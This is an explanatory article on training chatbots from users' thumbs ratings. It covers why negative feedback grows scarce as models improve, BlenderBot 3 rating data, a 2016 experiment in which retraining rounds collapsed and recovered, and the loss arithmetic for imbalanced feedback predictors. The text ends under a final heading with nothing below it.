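# Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in deployed chatbots: how a shortage of negative feedback makes training collapse

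## How a chatbot learns from thumbs, and how few thumbs it gets

Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button beside each reply. Pressing one gives binary feedback, a rating of that single reply as either positive or negative. Developers can collect these ratings while the chatbot is in public use and train its next version on them. The ratings cost much less than the judgements of paid annotators, and they cover the conversations that people choose to have.

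As a chatbot improves, it makes fewer mistakes and gets fewer thumbs-down, so the next round of training has fewer examples of what to avoid. Under some training methods, this shortage leads to collapse, where the model gives nearly the same output whatever the input. Its errors then bring more thumbs-down, the model recovers, and the cycle can start again. Whether a real chatbot runs this risk depends on how a rating reaches the model and how many ratings of each kind users give.

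### From a button press to a new model

A retraining round is one cycle of deploying a model, collecting ratings on its replies and training the next model on them. When a user writes a message, the chatbot assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far, and sends one reply drawn from that distribution. Researchers call a chatbot described this way a policy. The user usually reads the reply without rating it. Occasionally the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the operator stores the rating with the conversation and the reply. Once enough ratings have accumulated, engineers turn them into training data, train a new model and replace the old one.

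In one well-documented case, Meta put its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every message from the bot (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022). A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta planned to train the model in successive large batches, or rounds, rather than update it after each press.

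The arrangement resembles what computer scientists call a contextual bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler in front of a row of machines learns what the chosen machine pays and nothing about what the others would have paid; in the contextual version, the gambler also sees some information before each choice. For a chatbot the information is the conversation so far, the choice is a reply, and the payoff is the rating. A thumbs-down shows that this reply failed without showing which reply would have succeeded. A thumbs-up marks a reply as acceptable, though a better one may have existed. (Annotators who pick the better of two replies always produce one winner and one loser, so that kind of data stays balanced by construction. Ratings of single replies carry no such guarantee.)

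Learning from thumbs only partly resembles a textbook bandit problem. In a bandit problem, the learner gets a reward after every choice, whereas most chatbot replies get no rating, and users decide which ones do. A reply also influences what the user writes next, so the chatbot partly shapes the situations it will face.

Still, one feature of the bandit carries over fully: only the reply that the model gave can earn a rating. The model's own accuracy therefore sets the mix of labels for its successor. Suppose that a share *a* of the replies is good, that a good reply gets a thumbs-up with probability *u*, and that a bad reply gets a thumbs-down with probability *d*. Leave mistaken ratings aside for the moment. The base rate, which is the share of all rated replies that are positive, is then

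base rate = *a·u* / (*a·u* + (1 − *a*)·*d*)

The number of positives for each negative equals *a*/(1 − *a*) multiplied by *u*/*d*. If users are as ready to praise as to complain, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time collects 4 positives for each negative. At 90% it collects 9, and at 99% it collects 99. Out of 10,000 ratings, 2,000, 1,000 and 100 respectively are negative. Such a large difference between the two counts is called a class imbalance. If users complain more readily than they praise, the ratio is lower but still grows as the chatbot improves. When *d* is three times *u*, a chatbot that is right 99% of the time still collects 33 positives for each negative.

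Growth in traffic can hide part of this shortage. If a service grows to ten times as many users and cuts its error rate to a tenth, it receives as many thumbs-down as before, but they make up a smaller share of the training data. A training method may be sensitive to either the count or the share.

Ratings also become outdated as the model changes. On-policy data are replies from the model now in training, not an older version, together with the ratings of those replies. Batch retraining only approximates this, because the ratings are of the deployed model's replies and each training step makes the new model differ more from the deployed one. Older data can still help. Shuster and colleagues report that feedback on models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) helped improve one with 175 billion. But an old thumbs-down may mark a mistake that the current model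 no longer makes, and any new kind of mistake appears only in new ratings.

### Three uses of a rating

Developers can use reward-based imitation, which trains the model to repeat replies that users liked. A thumbs-down then only keeps a reply out of the training set. They can also train a feedback predictor, a separate model that estimates how a user will react to a reply, and use its estimates where no user gave a rating. A reward model trained on thumbs is one such predictor. Or they can update the policy directly, raising the probability of liked replies and lowering that of disliked ones.

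In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a follow-up to BlenderBot 3, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a predictor on 94,428 thumbs from the chatbot's public website. It classified 80.7% of test replies correctly, and 82.0% after they removed users whose ratings often disagreed with the predictor. A predictor trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels, less than a quarter as many, reached 88.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers' labels, since annotators also labelled the test replies, but it suggests that a thumb from a website user is less useful for training than a paid annotator's judgement.

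The team then tried several ways of training a 3-billion-parameter chatbot on the data. For disliked replies they used the Cringe loss, which takes each word or word fragment of a bad reply and trains the model to prefer an alternative that it already considers likely. One measure of success was how closely the chatbot's wording matched replies that experts had approved or supplied, on a scale from 0 to 100. The starting model scored 16.52, and training directly on the users' thumbs lowered this to 15.22. Training on the predictor's labels for all the replies, including the great majority that users hadn't rated, raised the score to 17.48. Imitating only the replies that the predictor labelled good gave 16.64, so the negative labels helped somewhat. A second pass, in which the predictor labelled fresh replies from the newly trained model, brought the score to 17.76. The differences are small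 and the measure is crude, but the results agree with the team's conclusion that raw thumbs were too sparse or too noisy to use without a predictor.

Human evaluators judged 94.4% of replies from the full-size model, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. The ratio of good replies to bad ones therefore rose from about 6 to about 17. One successful round can thus remove more than half of the bad replies that would have drawn justified complaints in the next round.

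### What users of BlenderBot 3 pressed

BlenderBot 3 was a weak chatbot by present standards and its figures are old, but they are unusually complete because Meta published the ratings by reason and paid crowdworkers to check them. The table compares the early counts from Shuster and colleagues with the larger set that Xu and colleagues analysed, which runs from the launch on 5 August 2022 to 17 November 2022. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

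| Share of the bot's messages | Early data, 3B model | Early data, 175B model | August to November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 15,088 | 9,197 | 2,762,243 |
| Liked | 3.41% | 4.0% | 2.26% |
| Disliked as off topic | 1.49% | 1.15% | 0.85% |
| Disliked as nonsensical or incorrect | 1.25% | 1.10% | 1.04% |
| Disliked as rude or inappropriate | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| Disliked as spam | 0.03% | 0.12% | no separate figure |
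| Disliked for another reason | 0.35% | 0.46% | 0.21% |
| All dislikes | 3.16% | 2.99% | 2.20% |
| Base rate | 52% | 57% | 51% |

The two early columns come from different periods, so the gap between the models may reflect a change in users. In the larger set, 31% of users pressed a button at least once and 19% of conversations contained a rating, but fewer than 5% of messages received one. A separate count in the same paper lists 51,338 likes and 55,798 dislikes, which would make likes 48% of ratings. By either count, positives and negatives were about even, so class imbalance was not a concern.

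Crowdworkers judged 83.1% of the bot's messages good, so the even split did not mean that half of the replies were bad. Users reacted more readily to bad replies than to good ones, and they also pressed thumbs-down on replies that a stranger would find acceptable.

The two teams used different rules to measure agreement between users and crowdworkers, so their results differ. Shuster and colleagues asked three crowdworkers about each message from the smaller model and counted it as disliked if any one of them disliked it. By this standard, crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. Xu and colleagues went by the majority of the three. The majority approved of 89.7% of the messages that users liked, but also of 38.4% of those that users marked off topic, 45.8% of those marked inappropriate, 53.2% of those marked nonsensical and 70.5% of those disliked for other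 reasons. Across these four groups of disliked messages, weighted by size, the majority approved of nearly half.

Combining these shares with the message counts gives estimates of how often users rated replies. A bad reply drew a thumbs-down about 5.8% of the time. A good reply drew a thumbs-up about 2% of the time and a thumbs-down about 1.2% of the time. The thumbs-down on good replies matter a great deal as a chatbot improves. If these rates stayed the same while the share of good replies rose to 99%, a million replies would attract some 12,600 thumbs-down, with fewer than 600 of them on bad replies. Thumbs-down would not vanish from the data, as they do in the simple formula, but almost none of them would identify a bad reply.

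The estimate may be unfair to users, because the person who asked a question often knows better than a crowdworker whether the answer helped. Some of the disagreement may also be the crowdworkers' error. The estimate is still a reason to treat the number of thumbs-down as an upper limit on the number of real mistakes the ratings caught.

Some kinds of users also rated messages less often than others. Xu and colleagues looked separately at conversations in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. Most of these were with people who were testing or abusing the bot. Crowdworkers judged 77.2% of the bot's replies in these conversations to be good, compared with 85.5% in the rest. Yet the users were less inclined to rate anything, so they disliked only about 1.6% of the bot's messages, compared with 2.4% in ordinary conversations. They also liked a smaller share.

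### Thumbs in current products

Ratings of newer products are clearly more positive than negative. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 563,612 ratings that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave between October 2024 and November 2025, with nearly equal numbers from each full month. Overall, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The monthly share fell from 75.7% to 72.8% by December 2024, then rose, with small reversals, to 83.7% in October 2025. From that December to that October, the share of thumbs-down fell by two fifths, from 27.2% to 16.3%.

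The retraining arithmetic predicts a series of this shape for a chatbot that keeps improving, but the match does not establish that improvement is the cause. Users choose whether to rate, and the team warns that the mix of people who do may have changed over the period. The subjects of the rated conversations also changed, with software development, the largest category, losing share. Discussing another trend in the same data, the team suggests that complaints about basic failures may become rarer as models grow more capable. The imbalance at the end of the series was moderate, at about five positive ratings for each negative one, though it may be larger within particular kinds of task. Ratings of ChatGPT also differ by task. *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes a passage from the 2025 working paper "How People Use ChatGPT" which says that requests for information or advice do better in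 direct user feedback.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant inside Google's own programming software, gives the best recent figure for how often users rate replies. The study randomly sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests between 10 March and 11 May 2025. In those nine weeks they had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, containing some 36,000 user turns. They pressed a thumb on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, spread over roughly 2% of the conversations. The researchers attribute the low rate to people having little reason to interrupt their work to press a button. At that rate, a tool needs well over a million turns to gather 10,000 ratings, and if five in six of those were positive, fewer than 2,000 would be negative.

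People give feedback much more often when they have agreed to do so in advance. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which eleven participants used an AI agent for genetic analysis and submitted feedback after each completed analysis. They gave feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, with individual rates from 67% to 100%. These rates are low estimates because one analysis could take several conversations. Eleven committed participants don't represent the general public, but the contrast shows that thumbs are scarce largely because of the setting in which people see the buttons.

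### Written reactions run the other way

A button also restricts what a user can express. *Constraining Participation* (2024) examines this problem in the feedback features of chatbot interfaces. Users can also react to a reply in their next message. An unprompted remark such as "That's wrong, try again" is a rating of the previous reply, and developers can convert such remarks into labels.

In the Google study, Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of each developer message that followed a reply. To avoid false alarms, they excluded pasted error logs and judged only the developer's own words. About 7% of all user turns were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral; the rest were opening messages, which have no earlier reply to react to. Written complaints were about twelve times as common as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings combined.

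These percentages are approximate. When two of the authors labelled samples by hand, the automatic label matched theirs for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. Neutral turns are by far the largest group, so even a modest error rate there could mean that the method missed many reactions. The automatic labels did show some agreement with the thumbs, as the two were significantly associated on the 32 turns that had both a thumb and a non-neutral label.

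Feedback is lopsided among other users too, not just programmers. *WildReward* (2026) applies an automatic classifier to follow-up messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. About 17% of these messages contained negative feedback, 1% positive, and 82% neither. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages in another set of conversations.

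Written feedback looks plentiful when counted by conversation instead of by message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) used an extraction method that found feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat and in 454 of the first 1,000 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. The restriction to multi-turn conversations matters because a user who leaves after one answer cannot have written a reaction to it. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 across the whole collection.

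Nam and colleagues offer a plausible reason why written feedback is mostly complaints. A user who wants a better answer has to explain what was wrong with the last one, while praise gets the user nothing further. Buttons remove this incentive to complain, because a thumbs-down does not fix the answer on the screen and takes one press, just like a thumbs-up.

Written complaints do not always indicate a poor answer either. *WildReward* describes cases where a chatbot correctly refuses a sensitive request and the user objects anyway. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise treats refusals and badly worded prompts as possible causes to rule out before attributing a complaint to a poor answer.

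Whether positive or negative feedback is scarce therefore depends on how it is collected. Developers who train on Claude-style thumbs have a surplus of positives, which probably grows as the model improves, while those who train on written reactions start with many negatives and hardly any positives. The same chatbot could supply both kinds of data in the same month. A figure such as "80% positive" reflects a product's buttons and the people who press them, and doesn't measure the chatbot's accuracy.

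### What silence means

With either channel, most replies get no verdict, and a missing verdict can mean either approval or dissatisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* attributes the rarity of praise to satisfied users, who often simply end the conversation. But dissatisfied users leave too. Among Google's developers, those who did not return to the assistant in the second four weeks of the comparison had tended to write more negative messages in the first four. The correlation was weak, at 0.15, and many other things affect whether a person keeps using a tool.

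Crowdworkers judged 82.5% of a sample of BlenderBot 3's unrated messages good, about the same share as for all its messages. At that rate, about 460,000 of the 2.64 million unrated messages were bad, roughly eight times the number of thumbs-down of every kind. If Meta's researchers had treated every unrated message as a thumbs-up, they would have labelled all of those bad messages as good. They would also have raised the base rate from about 50% to 98%, creating a severe class imbalance without improving the chatbot.

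## The 2016 experiment in which accuracy collapsed and recovered in turn

The main evidence for the oscillation comes from a small laboratory version of the retraining loop. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop* (2016), Li, Miller and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained a question-answering network on a teacher's reactions to its answers, collected reactions to the new version's answers, and trained again. Under one training method, accuracy on test questions over six rounds was 0.99, 0.96, 1.00, 0.30, 1.00 and 0.29. The team attributed the collapses to a shortage of negative reactions, which fits the published figures in most rounds but not all.

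### A scripted teacher

The teacher was a computer script. It asked a question from a fixed set, the network picked an answer, and the script replied according to whether the answer was right. The round-by-round results come from bAbI, a collection of very short artificial stories. In a typical one, Mary goes to the hallway, John goes to the bathroom and Mary moves on to the kitchen. The teacher then asks where Mary is. A single sentence of the story contains the answer to each question. bAbI supplied 1,000 questions for training and another 1,000 for testing. The team also used WikiMovies, a set of roughly 100,000 questions about films.

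A member of the team had already designed ten versions of the task, which differ in what the teacher gives back. In Task 2, as Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, describes it, the teacher only tells the learner whether the answer was right, in one of several wordings. In Task 3, the teacher also supplies the correct answer after a wrong one, for example "No, the answer is kitchen." A right answer earns a phrase such as "Yes, that's right!" and a separate numerical reward, comparable to a nod. Task 6 differs from Task 3 in one respect: only about half of the right answers, picked at random, earn the reward. (An illustration in the appendix to the later paper has the Task 6 teacher reply only "Sorry, wrong", but the main text and Weston's original description both include the correct answer.)

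### How the network finds an answer

The learner was a memory network, which answers a question by looking up relevant sentences. It represents every word as a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. For each sentence of the story, the network adds up the word vectors and stores the sum.

To answer a question, the network compares the question's vector with each stored sentence and gives more weight to the closer matches. It adds the weighted sentences to the question's vector and can then repeat the search with the new vector. Finally, it compares the result with the vector of each candidate answer, such as "kitchen" or "bathroom", and converts the scores into probabilities, without composing a sentence of its own.

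### Learning to answer by predicting the reply

Engineers usually train such a network on questions paired with the right answers. In Weston's alternative, forward prediction, the network learns to predict what the teacher will say about an answer, and it learns to answer questions in the process. This method needs neither right answers nor rewards.

Write *q* for the vector that the network has formed from the question and the story, *y*(*i*) for the vector of candidate answer *i*, and *c* for the answer that the learner actually gave. The network first computes its own probability for each candidate:

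*p*(*i*) = exp(*q* · *y*(*i*)) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*(*j*))

It then forms a weighted sum of the candidates, with a mark on the chosen one:

*o* = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) × (*y*(*i*) + *β* × [*i* = *c*])

The square bracket equals 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for every other. The mark *β* is itself a vector, and the network learns its values. Multiplying out makes the design easier to see:

*o* = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) *y*(*i*) + *p*(*c*) *β*

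So the strength of the mark in *o* is the probability that the network itself assigns to the chosen answer. In the last step the network adds *o* to *q* and compares the sum with the vector *r*(*k*) of each possible reply from the teacher:

P(reply *k*) = exp((*q* + *o*) · *r*(*k*)) / Σₘ exp((*q* + *o*) · *r*(*m*))

Training raises the probability of the reply that the teacher really gave.

Suppose the learner answered "bedroom" and the network now gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 and "bedroom" 0.02. The mark is then very weak, which suggests a negative reply, and the vector for "kitchen" dominates the sum, which suggests the correction "No, the answer is kitchen." If the network had given "bedroom" the highest probability instead, it would have predicted approval, and the error would have shifted its probabilities towards "kitchen". The given answer can differ from the network's most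 probable answer now because an earlier version may have chosen it or the learner may have answered at random. After training, engineers remove the last step and use the probabilities *p*(*i*) to answer questions.

This procedure doesn't label "yes" as better than "no". Weston argues that it still works because predicting whether the teacher will approve requires knowing the right answer. That is true only if the teacher sometimes disapproves. If the teacher always approves, the network can predict approval regardless of the probabilities it gives the candidate answers.

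Weston tested the method on answers from a fixed source that was right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. When the teacher also gave the correct answer, as in Task 3, forward prediction reached 99%, 96% and 99% accuracy on bAbI. When the teacher only said whether the answer was right, as in Task 2, it reached 93%, 54% and 30%. A shortage of *positive* replies was therefore very damaging without corrections but nearly harmless with them. Weston did not try a source that was nearly always right, as a good chatbot would be when its answers are used to train the next one.

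Accuracy also depended on how varied the mistakes were. In the main tests, the wrong answers were random guesses. When Weston replaced half of them with the fixed answer "bathroom", accuracy on Task 2 with the 50% source fell from 93% to 68%. A deployed chatbot's mistakes are probably closer to this repetitive kind.

### Six rounds of retraining

Li and colleagues replaced the fixed source with the network's own answers, so each version determined the training data of the next. In one set of experiments, they updated the network after each small batch of answers. In another, which was closer to a retraining round, each batch had as many questions as the full training set. An untrained network answered the first batch. The team trained on each batch until the network stopped improving, then deployed the new version to collect the next.

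They compared forward prediction with reward-based imitation, which trains only on the rewarded answers, and with a combination of the two methods in one network. They also tried forward prediction with balancing, and with exploration, in which the learner gave random answers to a quarter or a half of the questions (rates of 0.25 and 0.5). The baseline was plain imitation, which copies all the network's earlier answers, right or wrong. The table gives test accuracy on Task 6.

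| Method, Task 6 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Plain imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Forward prediction | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Both combined | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Forward prediction, balanced | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
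| Forward prediction, exploration 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Forward prediction, exploration 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On Task 3, where every right answer earned a reward, forward prediction was even less stable. (The paper prints "99" in two cells of round 5, evidently for 0.99.)

| Method, Task 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
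|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based imitation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forward prediction | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Both combined | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Forward prediction, balanced | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Forward prediction, exploration 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
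| Forward prediction, exploration 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The team attributes the swings in accuracy in the Task 6 series to the balance of feedback in each batch. By the third round, the network was so accurate that the next batch contained too few negative replies. Training on that batch made the network give the same response to every input. Its many errors made the following batch more balanced, so the network recovered, became accurate and collapsed again.

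Collapsed networks scored between 0.19 and 0.30, about as well as a network that had never received usable feedback. Forward prediction had earlier scored between 0.23 and 0.30 in Weston's Task 1, where the teacher gives no reaction to the answer.

Li and colleagues do not make clear whether each round continued training the previous round's network or started with a new one. If training continued, a network that could answer every test question lost that ability within one round, whereas a new network would only have failed to learn from a bad batch. This matters for deployed chatbots because developers usually start retraining from a model that already works.

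Reward-based imitation didn't oscillate on either task. It ignores negative replies, and its supply of rewarded answers grows as the network improves. Task 6 slowed it down because half of the right answers went unrewarded. In the small-batch experiments, it could get stuck on a few answers unless the learner explored. It needed no exploration in the full rounds. The team thought this was probably because the untrained network's answers were varied enough to include many kinds of right answer.

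Adding reward-based imitation to forward prediction also removed the oscillation. The combined method's accuracy never fell below 0.94, plausibly because the network could still learn from rewarded answers when the replies carried little information.

The balanced version was just as steady. To balance the data, the team picked one of the teacher's replies at random, then picked one of the stories seen so far that had received that reply. This method also replayed old data, so negative replies stayed available after the network had stopped making mistakes. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of keeping old negative replies from the benefit of sampling them more often.

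### Counting the negative replies

The accuracies offer a test of the team's explanation. A network that answers 96% of questions correctly will get about 40 of its next 1,000 wrong, and so receive about 40 negative replies. With an exploration rate of 0.25, about 250 of the 1,000 answers are random. If one random guess in six is right, about 208 of those answers draw negative replies, and the network's errors on the other 750 questions add more.

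The next table applies this arithmetic to forward prediction. Each cell gives the estimated number of negative replies in a round's training data, followed by the accuracy after training on that data. An accuracy printed as 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 up, so the estimate based on it is a range from 0 to 5.

| Round | Task 6 | Task 3 | Task 6, exploration 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 → 0.96 | 0–5 → 0.19 | 240 → 0.88 |
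| 3 | 40 → 1.00 | 810 → 0.86 | 300 → 0.94 |
| 4 | 0–5 → 0.30 | 140 → 0.30 | 250 → 0.26 |
| 5 | 700 → 1.00 | 700 → 0.99 | 760 → 0.64 |
| 6 | 0–5 → 0.29 | 10 → 0.22 | 480 → 0.99 |

Without exploration, the explanation fits the highest and lowest scores well. A perfect or nearly perfect score preceded a collapse all three times, and accuracy always recovered substantially in the round after a collapse. On Task 6, the explanation fits the whole series if about 10 negative replies are enough and 5 are too few.

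On Task 3, however, accuracy fell to 0.22 after about 10 negative replies. Forward prediction doesn't use rewards, and Tasks 3 and 6, as the main text describes them, differ only in their rewards, so for this method the first two columns are effectively two runs of the same experiment. The difference between their results suggests that chance has a large effect near the threshold. The published tables give one figure per round and don't show the spread over repeated runs.

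The fall from 0.86 to 0.30 on Task 3 is harder to explain by a shortage of negative replies. An accuracy of 0.86 implies about 140 of them, while about 40 had been enough on Task 6. The network may have memorised its training questions. It could then have answered nearly all of them correctly while missing 14% of the test questions, and the next batch would have held far fewer than 140 negative replies. This is a guess, because the tables give accuracy on test questions only. Alternatively, the errors may have been too similar, as with Weston's repeated "bathroom".

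Memorisation cannot explain the fall to 0.26 under exploration, because random answers alone produce about 200 negative replies however well the network has learned the questions. By this estimate, rounds 2, 3 and 4 had similar numbers of negatives, but two ended with good accuracy and one ended in collapse. The next round had about three times as many negatives and reached only 0.64. On Task 3, accuracy never fell below 0.88 at the same rate of exploration.

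A near-total absence of negative replies thus seems enough to make forward prediction collapse, at least in this network, but it does not seem necessary. Some other instability in training, perhaps an unlucky run, seems to have caused at least one of the falls, so scarce negatives may not be the cause of a similar drop in a real system.

### Differences from thumbs on a chatbot

The network in these experiments learned to predict written replies, and the negative replies contained the right answer, so it lost these corrections when negative replies disappeared. The corrections were very useful in the first round. The untrained network had given mostly wrong answers, so most of the replies were negative, and training on them brought forward prediction to an accuracy of 0.99 or better.

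A thumbs-down contains no correction. Task 2 is closer to a thumbs button because its feedback just marks answers right or wrong, but the two published series of full retraining rounds cover only Tasks 3 and 6. Weston's results for Task 2 suggest that a model trained to predict thumbs ratings would do worse if either positive or negative ratings were very scarce, but they don't establish how few negative ratings would be too few.

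The 2016 design also used one network both to predict reactions and to answer questions, so when its predictions failed, its answers immediately got worse. Many current systems separate the two tasks. A separate feedback predictor, like the one Meta's researchers trained for BlenderBot 3x, can degrade without changing the chatbot until someone trains the chatbot on its output.

Li and colleagues tested human teachers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They first trained a network on 1,000 film questions written by workers, along with the correct answers. This network scored 0.333 on about 8,000 test questions. It then answered 10,000 more questions, and workers wrote a reaction to each answer. Unlike most chatbot users, the workers could see the correct answers.

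Forward prediction on these reactions gave an accuracy of 0.358. Reward-based imitation gave 0.375 when every right answer earned a reward. Combining the two methods gave 0.431 to 0.443, depending on how many right answers were rewarded. Supervised training on 5,000 right answers gave 0.429. With scripted replies to the same 10,000 answers, forward prediction scored 0.361 when the script supplied corrections but only 0.188 when it gave just a verdict, well below the 0.333 of the network that had seen no feedback.

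The human test covered a single round and could hardly have produced the collapse, because a network that gets two thirds of its questions wrong receives plenty of negative feedback. The team also ran a second round with scripted feedback, a mixture of bare verdicts and corrections, starting from an accuracy of 0.478. Negative feedback was still plentiful, and accuracy ended between 0.493 and 0.504 at every level of exploration, from none to entirely random answers.

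Finally, the network was tiny by present standards. Its trainable part was little more than one vector per word and the mark *β*, whereas a modern chatbot starts retraining with billions of parameters and broad knowledge of language. A NeurIPS reviewer of Weston's paper already found it hard to see how a similar method would handle real dialogue.

### Later work with large language models

No one appears to have published a repetition of the retraining-rounds experiment using a large language model. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), includes the original work as a chapter, so it is not independent confirmation. Some newer studies share parts of the design.

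The closest work is *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites forward prediction as a forerunner. Song, Chen and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, for correct answers while also training it to predict a larger model's written critiques of its answers. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 0.058 to 0.880, compared with 0.373 for training on rewards alone. On another puzzle it reached 0.978, so errors had become rare by the end of training, but the final score had not collapsed.

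That is mildly reassuring, but the study did not isolate the effect of scarce negative feedback. The model learned from rewards as well as critiques, much like the combined method that stayed stable in 2016. It also received new critiques throughout training, whereas the 2016 network trained to convergence on one large batch at a time.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, trained a model in separate rounds, using a close relative of reward-based imitation. They gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains and had a program check its solutions. They then trained the next version on the correct solutions from that version and earlier ones. After five rounds, the model solved 196% more problems in two domains and 401% more in the third, with only slight fluctuations in the later rounds.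 This agrees with the steady rise of reward-based imitation in 2016, although the team cautions that filtering out incorrect solutions may only delay a collapse.

Researchers are also still using models to predict users' reactions. In *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) had a language model predict whether a sales assistant's reply would resolve a customer's problem. They improved the model's written instructions without changing its parameters. It reached more than 75% accuracy, but on data they had first balanced to about half resolved and half unresolved. They did not collect reactions to an improved assistant, so the imbalance that such an assistant would create never arose.

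The scripted teacher in the 2016 experiment could object only to wrong answers, so it had nothing to criticize once the model stopped making errors. A more capable critic might continue to find faults. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a language model used written feedback to learn to negotiate. Early comments were about basic errors, such as repeatedly rejecting low offers and using dismissive language. After the model improved, comments on the same scenario were about subtler faults, such as overcomplicated bonus schemes and the lack of a clear closing offer.

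## Why a feedback predictor stops learning when nearly all ratings are positive

If 99% of ratings are thumbs-up, a feedback predictor that predicts a thumbs-up for every reply is right 99% of the time. It already scores close to perfect on the usual training objective without having learned anything about the replies. Using the content of the replies can improve its score only slightly, and it has few thumbs-down ratings to learn from. Retraining turns this problem into a repeating cycle only if other conditions also hold, mainly that each round discards the older ratings and that learning fails abruptly when thumbs-down ratings run short.

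### What ignoring the reply costs

The usual objective is cross-entropy, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened. If *p* is the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, the penalty, measured in nats, is −ln *p* after a thumbs-up and −ln(1 − *p*) after a thumbs-down. When *p* is 0.5, the penalty is 0.693 nats either way. When *p* is 0.99, the penalty is 0.010 nats after a thumbs-up and 4.605 after a thumbs-down.

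Now take a predictor that ignores the reply and gives the same *p* every time. If *b* is the base rate, its average cost is

*C*(*p*) = −*b* ln *p* − (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *p*)

The derivative is zero at *p* = *b*, so the best constant prediction is the base rate. The table lists the loss for this prediction and, in the last column, *b*(1 − *b*), which controls the size of the gradient.

| Base rate | Cost of always predicting it (nats per rating) | Negatives in 10,000 ratings | *b*(1 − *b*) |
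|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 5,000 | 0.2500 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 2,000 | 0.1600 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 1,000 | 0.0900 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 10 | 0.0010 |

Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so reading the replies can reduce a predictor's loss by at most the amount in the second column. The real reduction is smaller, because nobody can fully predict which button a user will press. When 99% of ratings are positive, a predictor that moves from 0.5 to 0.99 for every reply removes 92% of its loss without using the reply. Ratings in current products are less skewed than this. At the 83.7% base rate of Claude's ratings in October 2025, the constant prediction still has a loss of 0.44 nats.

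A small saving is still a saving, and a predictor with unlimited data and training time would take it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a thumbs-up for a reply *x* are

ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)) + ln(P(*x* | thumbs-up) / P(*x* | thumbs-down))

The base rate appears only in the first term, which is the same for every reply. If the chatbot keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, an ideal predictor ranks replies just as well when 99% of ratings are positive as when 50% are. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) builds on Owen's analysis of the extreme case, in which one class grows without limit while the other stays the same size. Even then, logistic regression, the simplest predictor of this type, usually learns useful weights. So imbalance alone doesn't make ignoring the reply the best solution, but a predictor has trouble reaching a better one with limited training and few negatives.

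### A weaker gradient and fewer examples

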